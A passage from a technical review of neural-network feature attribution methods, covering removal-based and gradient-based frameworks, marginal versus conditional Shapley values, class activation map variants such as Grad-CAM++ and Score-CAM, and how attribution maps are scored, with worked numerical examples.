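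Covert and colleagues placed 26 published methods in this scheme, not counting minor variations. Their table lists about 14 ways of removing features, 6 outputs and 8 summaries. Any combination is possible, which gives more than 600 methods, and they built and compared over 60 new ones in the same paper. The scheme leaves out methods that don't remove features, such as gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and LRP.

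Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, kept the three choices but defined the summary step exactly. They showed that every removal-based attribution is a weighted sum of the model's outputs on different subsets of features. Each one is therefore a way of sharing a payoff in a cooperative game, even if the method's inventors weren't thinking about game theory.

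### Dividing up interactions

Splitting the output into separate effects shows where the weights come from. With two features, the effect of feature 1 alone is $v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset)$, and the interaction is whatever the separate effects fail to explain:

$$v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\emptyset)$$

In the ears example, each ear alone has an effect of 1, and the interaction is −1 because the second ear adds nothing. Occlusion gives each ear its own effect plus the whole interaction, which makes 0. Shapley values add half the interaction, which makes 1/2. A method that tests each ear alone ignores the interaction and gives 1.

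Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, extended this idea to gradient methods and to methods that pass scores backwards. They expand the network's output as a Taylor series, treat the terms with a single input as independent effects and the terms with several inputs as interactions, and describe each method by how it shares these out. Their example is a classifier that recognises a study room:

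$$f = 3x_{\text{book}}+2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$$

With all three objects present, the score is 5. Shapley values split the interaction of 2 equally among the objects, giving the book 3⅔ and the desk and lamp ⅔ each. Occlusion gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, which adds up to 9 because it counts the interaction three times.

Integrated Gradients agrees with Shapley values here, but it divides an interaction in proportion to the powers of the inputs. For $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero reference, it gives $(2/3,\,1/3)$, whereas Shapley values give $(1/2,\,1/2)$. Deng and colleagues consider an attribution faithful if it gives each input all of its independent effect and divides each interaction entirely among the inputs involved. Both splits meet this criterion, so it can't be used to choose between them.

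Their account of gradient times input is less convincing. They describe it as using one first-order term and no interactions, but in the study room it gives 5, 2 and 2, the same as occlusion, because the slopes at the input already include the effect of the other objects. The first-order term equals gradient times input only if the series starts from the input. For Shapley values, the series has to start from the reference, so the two descriptions use different expansions.

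Taylor series also don't apply directly to ReLU networks, because these have kinks. Deng and colleagues tested seven of the fourteen descriptions on a polynomial model and a small sigmoid network, both trained on handwritten digits. They reproduced the actual scores to within 3 per cent using only first- and second-order terms. The references were copies of the input with random noise added. If the noise was small, this test was easier than one with a black reference.

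### Fitting a simple model nearby

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, based their recipe on LIME's idea of fitting a simple model $g$ to the network $f$ around one input:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\;\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\;\ell(f,g,x,\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input $x$, the neighbourhood $\mathcal Z$ is the distribution of those changes, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far $g$ is from $f$. With a linear $g$, eight methods differ only in neighbourhood and loss. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion switch features off and compare the outputs of $f$ and $g$. C-LIME also compares outputs, but it adds noise to the input. The gradient methods compare the slopes of $f$ and $g$ instead.

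A linear model has constant slopes, so the least-squares match to the network's slopes is their average. Averaging over Gaussian noise gives SmoothGrad, which approaches the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. If $\xi$ instead multiplies the input by a random factor between 0 and 1, the result is Integrated Gradients with a zero reference. Restricting the factor to values near 1 gives gradient times input. Han and colleagues checked seven of the methods on 100 predictions from a network trained on life-expectancy data with 20 features. The fitted scores closely matched those from a standard software library.

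The recipe doesn't cover DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation, deconvolution or Grad-CAM, the best-known class activation map method. The methods it does cover fit partly by definition, because the mean of any set of numbers minimises the total squared distance to them. Any average of slopes therefore solves some problem of this kind.

The paper's main theoretical result is a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d(f,\mathcal G)$ be the worst error, over all inputs, of the best approximation to $f$ in the class $\mathcal G$ of simple models. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$. For example, if $f(x)=x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1, every straight line is off by at least 1/8 somewhere. The tangent at $x=1$, $2x-1$, is off by only 0.01 at $x=0.9$ but by 1 at $x=0$.

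No simple model can have a worst error below $d(f,\mathcal G)$, so proving the theorem only requires choosing a neighbourhood that contains the input where the explanation does worst. The theorem doesn't show that anyone would care about that neighbourhood, and the experiments are better evidence for that. Han and colleagues altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the life-expectancy prediction changed, with a smaller change counting as better. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when they set the features to zero, but SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when they added Gaussian noise instead. Both kinds of change are common, so the choice of neighbourhood matters in practice.

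Han and colleagues also propose choosing between methods by requiring that the explanation of a linear model return the model itself. SmoothGrad, C-LIME and the plain gradient pass because they return the weights $w_i$, but the other five methods return $w_ix_i$ and fail. That seems too harsh, because $w_ix_i$ is the usual measure of how much input $i$ added to the score, while $w_i$ is how much the score would change per unit of input.

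### The settings of eleven methods

Sarpong and Commey list five design choices: the value function $v$, the reference, the path, the distribution of altered inputs, and the quantity that a method conserves as it passes scores back through the network. Most methods involve only some of these. The table below merges the five choices into three columns.

| Method | What stands for absence | Inputs examined | How the scores arise |
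|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | nothing | the input only | size of the slope |
| SmoothGrad | nothing | noisy copies of the input | average slope |
| Gradient times input | zero, implicitly | the input only | slope times input value |
| LRP (epsilon rule) | zero, implicitly | the input only | score passed back in proportion |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | one reference input | the input and the reference | differences passed back layer by layer |
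| Integrated Gradients | one reference input | a straight line between the two | average slope times distance |
| Expected Gradients | many training examples | a straight line from each | the same, averaged over references |
| Occlusion | a grey patch or zeros | one removal at a time | drop in score |
| LIME for images | a fixed colour | random removals, mostly small ones | weighted linear fit |
| KernelSHAP | values from other data rows | random removals | linear fit with Shapley weights |
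| Conditional SHAP | values likely given the features present | all removals | average contribution |

Neighbouring rows often differ in a single column. Many published variants are single-column changes of this kind, and the same change can work on several methods. In *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, an earlier version of the Taylor approach, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) identified two common changes: averaging over several references, and treating positive and negative contributions separately. They noted that the first could be added to most methods.

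### Variants of Integrated Gradients

The straight line of Integrated Gradients is only one option. Any smooth path $\gamma(\alpha)$ from the reference to the input gives a valid set of scores:

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

By the chain rule, the scores always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. The path determines only how the inputs share that total. For $f=x_1x_2$, the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ gives $(1/2,\,1/2)$. Moving $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives $(0,\,1)$, because $x_1$ has no effect while $x_2$ is 0. The opposite order gives $(1,\,0)$. Averaging the scores over all orders gives Shapley values, so the choice of path connects the two families.

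Guided Integrated Gradients sets the direction of each step using the slopes at the current point. Its scores still add up to the correct total, but it can give different scores to two inputs that play identical roles in the function. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred version of the photograph and gradually sharpens it, which changes both the path and the reference. If it produces better maps than the original Integrated Gradients, that comparison alone can't show which change was responsible.

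Expected Gradients keeps the straight-line path and averages over references from the training data. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the references $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ give $(1/2,\,1/2)$ and $(0,\,1)$, so weighting them equally gives $(1/4,\,3/4)$. Sarpong and Commey's survey gives Expected Gradients the same formula as GradientSHAP, which it presents as a Shapley method. Another variant, XRAI, adds up Integrated Gradients scores over regions of the image and divides by each region's area, which makes the map easier to read but doesn't change the underlying scores.

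### Variants of Shapley values and LIME

Gevaert and Saeys list 15 methods that all use the Shapley formula. Nine explain the output for a single input and differ only in how they remove features. The oldest retrains the model without the removed features, and a later version replaces their values with ones drawn uniformly from all possible values. KernelSHAP takes replacement values from the data, and TreeSHAP uses the structure of a decision tree. The other six methods explain the model's error or the variance of its output. Zhang and colleagues give examples that score something other than features. Data Shapley scores training examples, and Neuron Shapley scores parts of the network.

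Some variants change only how the answer is estimated. With the same $v$ and enough samples, averaging over random feature orders gives the same answer as KernelSHAP's regression, so the two methods differ only in computing time and estimation error. If two methods use different $v$, more samples can't make their answers agree.

LIME's neighbourhood works more like $v$. Suppose that each missing ear multiplies the weight of a combination by $w$. The fit then gives each ear

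$$\phi=\frac{w}{1+w}$$

The earlier results of 1/2 and 1/3 are the cases $w=1$ and $w=1/2$. At $w=0.1$ each ear gets 0.09, and as $w$ approaches 0 the score approaches 0, which is the occlusion result. In this example, changing one number, which users usually leave at the software's default, therefore moves LIME's scores from the Shapley values to the occlusion scores.

RISE also hides random regions of an image, but it skips the regression. Each region's score is the network's average output over the images in which that region was visible. If all combinations are equally likely, each ear scores 1, and a patch of lawn scores 3/4 even though it has no effect. RISE can still rank the ears above the lawn, but its scores don't measure contributions.

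No choice of weights lets on-off removal detect the input's effect for some functions. For $f(x)=\sin(\pi x)$ at $x=1$, the output is 0 whether the input is kept or set to zero. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion with a zero replacement therefore all give the input a score of 0, although the slope there is about −3.14. Han and colleagues used functions of this type to argue that on-off removal is unreliable for continuous inputs.

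### Frameworks that hold too much

Calling these variants "settings" can make different methods look similar or even identical. The Taylor framework gives DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients the same formula for dividing interactions, but on the two-layer network in the previous section, DeepLIFT gave $(2/3,\,4/3)$ and Integrated Gradients gave $(1,\,1)$. Deng and colleagues analysed the methods that pass scores backwards one layer at a time, and DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients differ in how they combine layers.

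The most general recipe comes from Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. They begin with a model that outputs 1 inside a box of inputs and 0 elsewhere. Once a method has scores for every such box, it can build up the scores for any continuous model, because sums of boxes can approximate the model as closely as desired. The result is an integral of the model's outputs over all possible inputs:

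$$\phi_j(x,f)=\int f(y)\,d\mu_{j,x}(y)$$

The measure $\mu_{j,x}$ sets the weight of each input $y$ in the score for feature $j$, so choosing a method means choosing these weights. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that every method has this form if it meets two conditions. The scores for a sum of two models must equal the sum of their scores, and the scores must change only slightly when the model's output changes only slightly at every input.

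Some useless methods meet both conditions. For example, a method that puts all the weight on a black image gives every pixel of every photograph the same score. So belonging to the framework is no evidence that a method is good, or that it has much in common with the other methods in it.

The second condition also excludes some of the most popular methods. Adding $0.01\sin\big(10{,}000\,(x_1-x_2)\big)$ to any model with two inputs never changes the output by more than 0.01, but at $(1,1)$ it changes the slopes in $x_1$ and $x_2$ by 100 and −100. The Integrated Gradients scores from a zero reference change by the same amounts, because $x_1-x_2$ is 0 along the whole path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$.

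In another theorem, Taimeskhanov and Garreau combine a stricter version of the same condition with completeness, linearity and a score of 0 for any input that the model ignores. Together, these imply that a method's scores are close to slopes multiplied by distances from the reference. They take this as a sign that the usual axioms lead to something like gradient times input. The ripple shows that Integrated Gradients doesn't meet the stricter condition either. The theorem also allows a gap proportional to $d/2$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For a photograph of the usual size, $d/2$ is 75,264, so the theorem constrains the scores little for image networks.

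### One setting that changes the answer

Marginal and conditional Shapley values use the same formula and the same model, but they fill in missing features differently. The marginal version uses values from the data regardless of what the remaining features are. The conditional version uses only values that are likely given the remaining features. The two versions agree when the features are independent.

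Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications from two columns. Let $x_1$ be 1 for a high salary and $x_2$ be 1 for an expensive neighbourhood, and 0 otherwise. The model ignores the neighbourhood, so $f=x_1$. Half the applicants have high salaries, half live in expensive neighbourhoods, and the two columns match for 90 per cent of them. An applicant with a high salary and an expensive neighbourhood scores 1, and the average score is 0.5, so an explanation method has the difference of 0.5 to divide between the two columns.

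Knowing the salary alone fixes the output at 1 in both versions. Knowing only the neighbourhood leaves the marginal version at the average, $v(\{2\})=0.5$, but raises the conditional version to 0.9, because most people at expensive addresses have high salaries. The marginal scores are therefore

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-0.5)\big]=0.5,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\big[(0.5-0.5)+(1-1)\big]=0$$

and the conditional ones are

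$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-0.9)\big]=0.3,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\big[(0.9-0.5)+(1-1)\big]=0.2$$

The conditional version gives 40 per cent of the credit to a column that the model never uses. This is misleading if the bank wants to know whether the model relies on addresses, but reasonable if the bank wants to know how well an address predicts the model's score.

The marginal version also has a problem. Suppose now that the columns always match, and that a second model computes $f=x_1+4x_1(1-x_2)$. It gives every real applicant the same score as the first model. It differs only for people with high salaries and cheap addresses, whom it would score at 5, but there are no such people in the data.

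| Model | Columns match for | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 90% of applicants | (0.5, 0) | (0.3, 0.2) |
| $x_1$ | all applicants | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| $x_1+4x_1(1-x_2)$ | all applicants | (1.5, −1) | (0.25, 0.25) |

In the last row, the marginal version shows an expensive address counting heavily against the applicant. This is true of the formula, but it depends entirely on the model's output for an applicant who never occurs. The conditional version gives the same explanation for both models.

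Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. Covert and colleagues favour conditional removal, arguing that it is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues recommend the marginal version for almost all uses because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues reject the marginal version for risk management because it tests the model on implausible inputs. The example suggests that the choice should depend on whether the user is asking about the model's formula or its behaviour on real data.

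Readers often can't tell from a method's name which version it uses. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but KernelSHAP normally computes the marginal version. TreeSHAP can compute the marginal version or estimate conditional expectations from the splits in the tree. If a paper reports only "SHAP values" for correlated data, readers can't tell whether a score of 0.2 for the neighbourhood means that the model uses it.

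## How different are the many versions of class activation mapping?

Class activation maps make a good case study of small variations because there are many versions and most use the same formula. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers published since 2016 that propose, refine or analyse such maps, leaving out papers that only apply them. The search covered selected publishers and conferences, so the 57 don't include XGrad-CAM, HiResCAM or Smooth Grad-CAM++, which appear below.

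### One formula and seven sets of weights

A convolutional network turns a photograph into a stack of feature maps, small grids of numbers that each record where one learned pattern, such as fur, appears. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 maps of 14 by 14 positions. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, the class activation map for class $c$ is

$$L^c_{ij}=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha^c_k\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

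The ReLU removes positions that count against the class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) argued that these positions probably belong to other classes, and found that the maps located objects less well without the ReLU. Software usually rescales the finished map to run from 0 to 1, so multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change the result.

The methods differ mainly in the weights $\alpha_k$. In the table, $S$ is the class score, $g^k_{ij}=\partial S/\partial A^k_{ij}$ is its derivative with respect to the value at position $(i,j)$ of map $k$, and $Z$ is the number of positions in each map.

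| Method | Weight of feature map $k$ |
|---|---|
| CAM | $w_k$, the classifier's own weight for the map |
| Grad-CAM | $\frac1Z\sum_{ij}g^k_{ij}$ |
| Grad-CAM++ | $\sum_{ij}a^k_{ij}\,\text{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})$, with an extra coefficient $a^k_{ij}$ |
| XGrad-CAM | $\sum_{ij}g^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}\,\big/\,\sum_{ij}A^k_{ij}$ |
| Score-CAM | $f(x\circ H_k)-f(x_b)$, where $H_k$ is a mask made from map $k$ and $x_b$ a black image |
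| Ablation-CAM | $S-S_{\setminus k}$, the fall in the score when map $k$ is set to zero |
| LayerCAM | $\text{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})$, a separate weight at each position |

The original CAM works only on networks that average each feature map to one number and combine the averages in a single linear layer. VGG-16 ends differently, so using CAM on it meant replacing layers and retraining, which raised the network's error from 30.4 to 33.4 per cent in the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues. Grad-CAM needs no retraining because it calculates the feature maps' weights from gradients, and it works for any differentiable output, such as a word in a caption. On networks that CAM can handle, Grad-CAM produces the same map, so its contribution was to extend the calculation to many more networks.

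Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) designed XGrad-CAM to satisfy two axioms, sensitivity and conservation, as closely as possible. It averages the slopes, giving more weight to positions where the map is active. The main difference from Grad-CAM takes up five lines (116 to 120) of the script on their code page.

In *LayerCAM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues gave each position its own weight to get usable maps from earlier layers, whose grids are finer. They then merged the maps from several layers into one.

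### Eleven methods, eight maps

ResNets end with the averaging and single linear layer that CAM requires. The slope is therefore $g^k_{ij}=w_k/Z$ at every position of a map, so any average of the slopes is also $w_k/Z$. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM both use such an average as the map's weight, so both equal CAM on the last feature maps of a ResNet. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proved the same for HiResCAM, which multiplies each position's value by its own slope.

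For example, suppose that the last layer has three positions, covering a dog's head, its body and the lawn, and three feature maps:

| Feature map | Head | Body | Lawn | Weight for "dog" | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Floppy ears | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Grass | 0 | 3 | 6 | −1 | −3 |

Each map contributes its average times its weight to the score, which is 3. The weighted sum of the maps is 12 at the head, 3 at the body and −6 at the lawn. CAM, Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM all give $(1,\,0.25,\,0)$ after the ReLU and rescaling.

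LayerCAM leaves out the grass map because that map's slope is negative, and this raises the body's value to 0.5. Ablation-CAM uses the contributions 4, 2 and −3 as weights, which lowers the body's value to 0.17. These weights already depend on how active each map is, and the common formula multiplies them by the activation again, so strongly active maps count twice. All these methods still rank the head first, the body second and the lawn last.

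*MetaCAM* (Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues, 2023) combines 11 methods from a public software library by summing their maps and keeping the positions with the highest totals. Two of the 11, LayerCAM and GradCAMElementwise, are the same calculation whenever the feature maps contain no negative values, but the paper puts them in separate categories. LayerCAM applies the ReLU to the slope, and GradCAMElementwise applies it to the slope times the activation. On the last layer of a ResNet, Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM also coincide, so the 11 methods can produce at most eight different maps. One of the two networks in the study was a ResNet, and a consensus of all 11 methods on that layer would count some calculations two or three times.

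The differences matter more on VGG-16, which has several layers between its last feature maps and the class scores. The slopes vary with position there, and averaging them can give a score the wrong sign. Suppose a map has two positions, the first with value 4 and slope −1, and the second with value 0 and slope 3. Grad-CAM averages the slopes to get a weight of 1 and gives the first position a score of 4, although more activation there would lower the class score. XGrad-CAM's weight is −1, so the first position scores 0 after the ReLU. HiResCAM and LayerCAM also give it 0. Draelos and Carin proposed HiResCAM to avoid this kind of error.

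*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes Grad-CAM as gradient times input, computed at the last convolutional layer after averaging the gradient over positions. HiResCAM skips the averaging, so it is gradient times input at that layer, summed over the feature maps.

### What makes Grad-CAM++ better than Grad-CAM?

Chattopadhyay and colleagues proposed Grad-CAM++ to improve maps of photographs that contain several objects of the same class. They replaced Grad-CAM's plain average of slopes with a weighted sum of the positive ones, using coefficients $a^k_{ij}$ that have an elaborate derivation. In *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2022) examined the derivation and then tested whether the coefficients caused the improvement.

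The derivation starts by requiring the weighted feature maps to add up to the class score:

$$Y=\sum_k\Big(\sum_{ab}a^k_{ab}\,\text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ab}}\Big)\Big)\sum_{ij}A^k_{ij}$$

This gives one equation per class, but with an unknown coefficient for every position of every map, which makes 100,352 unknowns for the last layer of VGG-16. The equation therefore has infinitely many solutions, and choosing one requires further conditions.

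Chattopadhyay and colleagues got a single answer by dropping the ReLU and differentiating both sides twice, treating the coefficients as constants although they depend on the feature maps. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x=x^2$ for $\alpha$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $\alpha=2x$, when the answer is $\alpha=x$. They also show that the derivation omits several terms even if the coefficients are constant.

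To remove the higher derivatives, the derivation next assumes that $Y=e^S$, where $S$ is the network's ordinary class score. Lerma and Lucas point out that $Y=e^{\lambda S}$ would be just as legitimate for any positive $\lambda$, and would give different coefficients. With the usual choice of $\lambda=1$, the formula simplifies to

$$a^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{2+g^k_{ij}\sum_{ab}A^k_{ab}}$$

If the second term in the denominator is small, the coefficient is close to 1/2. A constant coefficient disappears when the map is rescaled, which leaves Grad-CAM with the negative slopes set to zero. Lerma and Lucas found that the coefficients for a sample image on VGG-16 mostly lay between about 0.48 and 0.53. They also clustered near 1/2 across 10,000 photographs from the ImageNetV2 test set.

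In a ResNet, the coefficients are close to 1/2 because the average map contributes little to the score. The slope is $w_k/Z$ everywhere, so the second term in the denominator is exactly the map's contribution. ResNet-50 has 2,048 maps in its last layer, so if the score is 20, the average contribution is about 0.01, which gives a coefficient of 0.498. Only maps with large contributions have coefficients noticeably below 1/2. In the dog example, fur gets 1/6 and floppy ears get 1/4, which gives the body a score of 0.4 instead of the 0.5 it gets from positive slopes alone. Compared with a plain sum of positive slopes, the Grad-CAM++ coefficients give less emphasis to pixels with strong positive contributions, although Eshghi and colleagues describe the method as giving them more.

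Lerma and Lucas also found a few extreme coefficients, as low as −1,398,101 and as high as 559,241, and call the formula numerically unstable. The instability is less serious than these values suggest, because when the feature maps contain no negative values, the denominator can approach zero only if the slope is negative, and the ReLU then multiplies the coefficient by zero.

Their main test used the 4,219 ImageNetV2 images for which VGG-16 gave the right class a probability above 0.5. They multiplied each image by its saliency map, which darkens the parts with low saliency, and ran the network again. A higher output for the right class counted as better. For each pair of methods, they took the logarithm of the ratio of the two outputs, so 0 means no difference. They ran the test with slopes of the class score and with slopes of the probability, which the network computes from the class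 scores using the softmax function.

| Comparison | Slopes of the score, mean (standard deviation) | Slopes of the probability, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ over Grad-CAM | 0.21 (0.64) | 0.24 (0.68) |
| Positive-gradient Grad-CAM over Grad-CAM | 0.15 (0.66) | 0.22 (0.68) |
| Grad-CAM++ over positive-gradient Grad-CAM | 0.06 (0.41) | 0.01 (0.11) |

Dropping the negative slopes therefore accounts for about 70 per cent of the average gain in the first column and 90 per cent in the second. Much of the gain came from a ReLU that takes a few characters of code, rather than from the coefficients that the derivation was meant to justify. Some software already applied this ReLU under the name Grad-CAM, so published results for "Grad-CAM" may come from the version with the ReLU or the one without it.

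The word "equivalent" in the title is justified for slopes of the probability but too strong for slopes of the score. A standard deviation of 0.41 means that the two variants' outputs can differ by a factor of about 1.5 on a typical image. An average difference of 0.06 over 4,219 images is too large to be chance, so the coefficients do have some effect, probably through the few maps with large contributions. In the first two rows, the spread is at least about three times the average gain, so plain Grad-CAM did better on many individual images. All these results come from one network and one masking test.

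Chattopadhyay and colleagues had come close to finding this. They reported that Grad-CAM++ did much worse without the ReLU that restricts it to positive slopes, which showed that the ReLU was necessary. If they had kept the ReLU and removed the coefficients, they would have seen that it was nearly sufficient.

### Weights without slopes

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) questioned the use of slopes. For one photograph, Wang and colleagues took three feature maps with Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021 and showed the network only the region that each map highlighted. The map with the largest weight raised the class score the least. Score-CAM therefore measures this rise for every feature map. It stretches the map to the size of the photograph, rescales it to a mask between 0 and 1, multiplies the photograph by the mask, and runs the network on the result. On VGG-16 this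 takes 512 runs, while Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass.

The published Score-CAM algorithm also passes the weights through a softmax, a step that the definition in the table leaves out. The softmax makes all the weights positive, as they are in Grad-CAM++. If three maps change the score by −2, 0 and 2, their weights become about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87, so even the map that lowers the score gets a positive weight. If the maps contain no negative values, the final ReLU then has no effect.

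Positive weights alone don't explain Score-CAM's results, though. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, Wang and colleagues kept only the highlighted half of the pixels and measured the average percentage fall in the class score, called Average Drop. It was 47.8 per cent for Grad-CAM, 45.5 for Grad-CAM++ and 31.5 for Score-CAM. But Score-CAM chooses its weights in a similar way, by masking the photograph with a map and measuring the class score. A deliberately trivial map called Fake-CAM can also do almost perfectly on Average Drop, so Score-CAM's lower figure is weak evidence that it is more faithful.

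### New variants from existing parts

The weight of a feature map is itself an attribution, but to a feature map instead of a pixel, so researchers have combined CAM with most of the methods from the earlier sections. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) replaces Grad-CAM's gradient terms with terms from Integrated Gradients. *Smooth Grad-CAM++* (2019) uses SmoothGrad's averaged gradients in Grad-CAM++. Relevance-CAM computes its weights with LRP, and LIFT-CAM uses DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values.

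Some of these combinations also give the same result on a ResNet. The class score is linear in the last layer's feature maps, and in a linear model a feature's Shapley value equals the change in score from removing that feature alone. Exact Shapley weights at that layer would therefore be the same as Ablation-CAM's.

Eshghi and colleagues sort their 57 papers into eight branches:

| Branch | What changes | Examples |
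|---|---|---|
| Explanations for convolutional networks | weights from slopes, relevance or Shapley values | Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LIFT-CAM |
| Gradient-free methods | weights from masking, removal or clustering | Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM |
| High-resolution maps | layers, image copies or classes combined | LayerCAM, Finer-CAM |
| Attention-gradient hybrids | extra training signals, or corrections for bias | SEAM, CI-CAM |
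| Explanations for transformers | relevance passed back through attention layers | two methods by Chefer, Gur and Wolf |
| Token-level maps | attention between class tokens and image patches | TS-CAM, Prompt-CAM |
| Foundation-model methods | help from large pretrained models, or use on them | gScoreCAM, S2C |
| Methods for specific convolutional networks | the network's training or pooling | CAM, Hide-and-Seek |

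The first two branches, among the largest, consist mostly of new ways to compute $\alpha_k$. Several of the other branches change something more basic.

### Changing the question

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, argued that CAM does badly on similar classes because it explains the wrong quantity. The blue grosbeak and the grandala are both blue birds that differ mainly in their wings. A map for "blue grosbeak" highlights the blue body, which raises the score for both species. Finer-CAM explains the difference between the two scores, $S^c-\gamma S^d$, where $d$ is the similar class. Because slopes of a difference are differences of slopes, the weights become

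$$\alpha_k=\alpha^c_k-\gamma\,\alpha^d_k$$

At $\gamma=0$ this is Grad-CAM. The default is 0.6, with the result averaged over the three most similar classes.

In the dog example, suppose a wolf classifier has the same weights for fur and grass but a weight of 0 for floppy ears. At $\gamma=0.6$, the body's score falls from 0.25 to 0.14. At $\gamma=1$, only the ears count, so the body scores 0. The new map shows why the network chose "dog" over "wolf", which Grad-CAM's map for "dog" can't show, however its weights are computed.

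Finer-CAM requires only a tiny change in code, since Selvaraju and colleagues had already noted that Grad-CAM can explain any differentiable output. It shows that the size of a change to the formula is a poor guide to how much the change matters. Grad-CAM++ has a much longer derivation, but it has the same purpose as Grad-CAM and produces a similar map.

Zhang and colleagues tested Finer-CAM by hiding the 5 per cent of pixels with the highest scores, then measuring how much more the probability of the correct class fell than that of a similar class. On a dataset of 525 bird species, this relative drop was 0.174 with Grad-CAM and 0.192 with Finer-CAM. The ordinary deletion score, which ignores the similar class, barely changed, from 0.079 to 0.076 (lower is better), and it stayed at 0.024 on two other datasets. This pattern would be expected if Finer-CAM finds the pixels that distinguish similar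 classes, but the results don't show that Grad-CAM is worse at finding the pixels that support the correct class. Finer-CAM also raised a localisation score from 0.582 to 0.629 on one of those two datasets, another collection of bird photographs.

Transformers required larger changes. A vision transformer cuts the photograph into patches and represents each as a list of numbers, called a token. Attention layers let the tokens exchange information with each other, and often with an extra "class token" that the network uses for its prediction. Eshghi and colleagues warn that attention shows where information flows but not which patches the decision depends on. Chefer, Gur and Wolf therefore pass relevance backwards through the attention layers and the connections that bypass them, which is closer to LRP than to a weighted sum of feature maps.

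Other transformer methods build the map into the network. MCTformer gives each class its own class token and uses that token's attention to the patches as the class's map. Prompt-CAM adds learned inputs for each class to a pretrained transformer. Both methods do more than change the weights used to compute a map, but their maps describe the modified network and may not describe the one a user already has.

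The same problem affects methods that train a network to produce better outlines. Hide-and-Seek covers random patches during training so the network learns to use more of each object. S2C trains a classifier with help from SAM, a large model that divides images into segments. Eshghi and colleagues note that the resulting map partly reflects what SAM has learned, so a clean outline around the dog may come more from SAM than from the evidence the classifier uses.

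## How are explanation methods scored, and can the scores be trusted?

Papers that propose a new attribution method usually report that it beats older ones on a numerical score, as Score-CAM did on Average Drop. The correct attributions for a real network are unknown, so most of these scores test an attribution map indirectly, by altering the input according to the map and measuring how the model's output changes. The choice of how to alter the input can determine which method scores best.

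### Four common scores

Deletion replaces pixels with a fill value, starting with those the map ranks highest, and tracks the model's output for the class. If those pixels matter to the model, the output falls quickly. The deletion score is the area under this curve, so lower is better. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill and restores the pixels in the same order. Its score is also the area under the output curve, but higher is better. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko popularised both scores in the 2018 paper that introduced RISE.

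For example, suppose the model is $f=3x_1+2x_2+x_3$ and the image has three patches with brightness 1, 1 and 4. The patches contribute 3, 2 and 4 to a total score of 9. Gradient times input ranks them by contribution, so the deletion test removes the third patch first, then the first, then the second. With black (zero) as the fill value, the score falls from 9 to 5, 2 and 0. The plain gradient ranks the patches by weight, and the score falls from 9 to 6, 4 and 0. The average score after each removal, a simple stand-in for the area, is 2.33 for gradient times input and 3.33 for the plain gradient. Gradient times input also scores better on insertion, with 6.67 against 5.67.

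Average Drop multiplies the image by the map, which darkens the parts with low scores, and runs the model on the result. If $y_n$ is the model's output for the class on image $n$ and $o_n$ is its output on the masked image, then over $N$ images

$$\text{Average Drop}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,y_n-o_n)}{y_n}$$

A fall in the output from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as 25 per cent, and a rise counts as 0. Average Increase is the percentage of images for which the output rises.

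### A map that highlights almost everything

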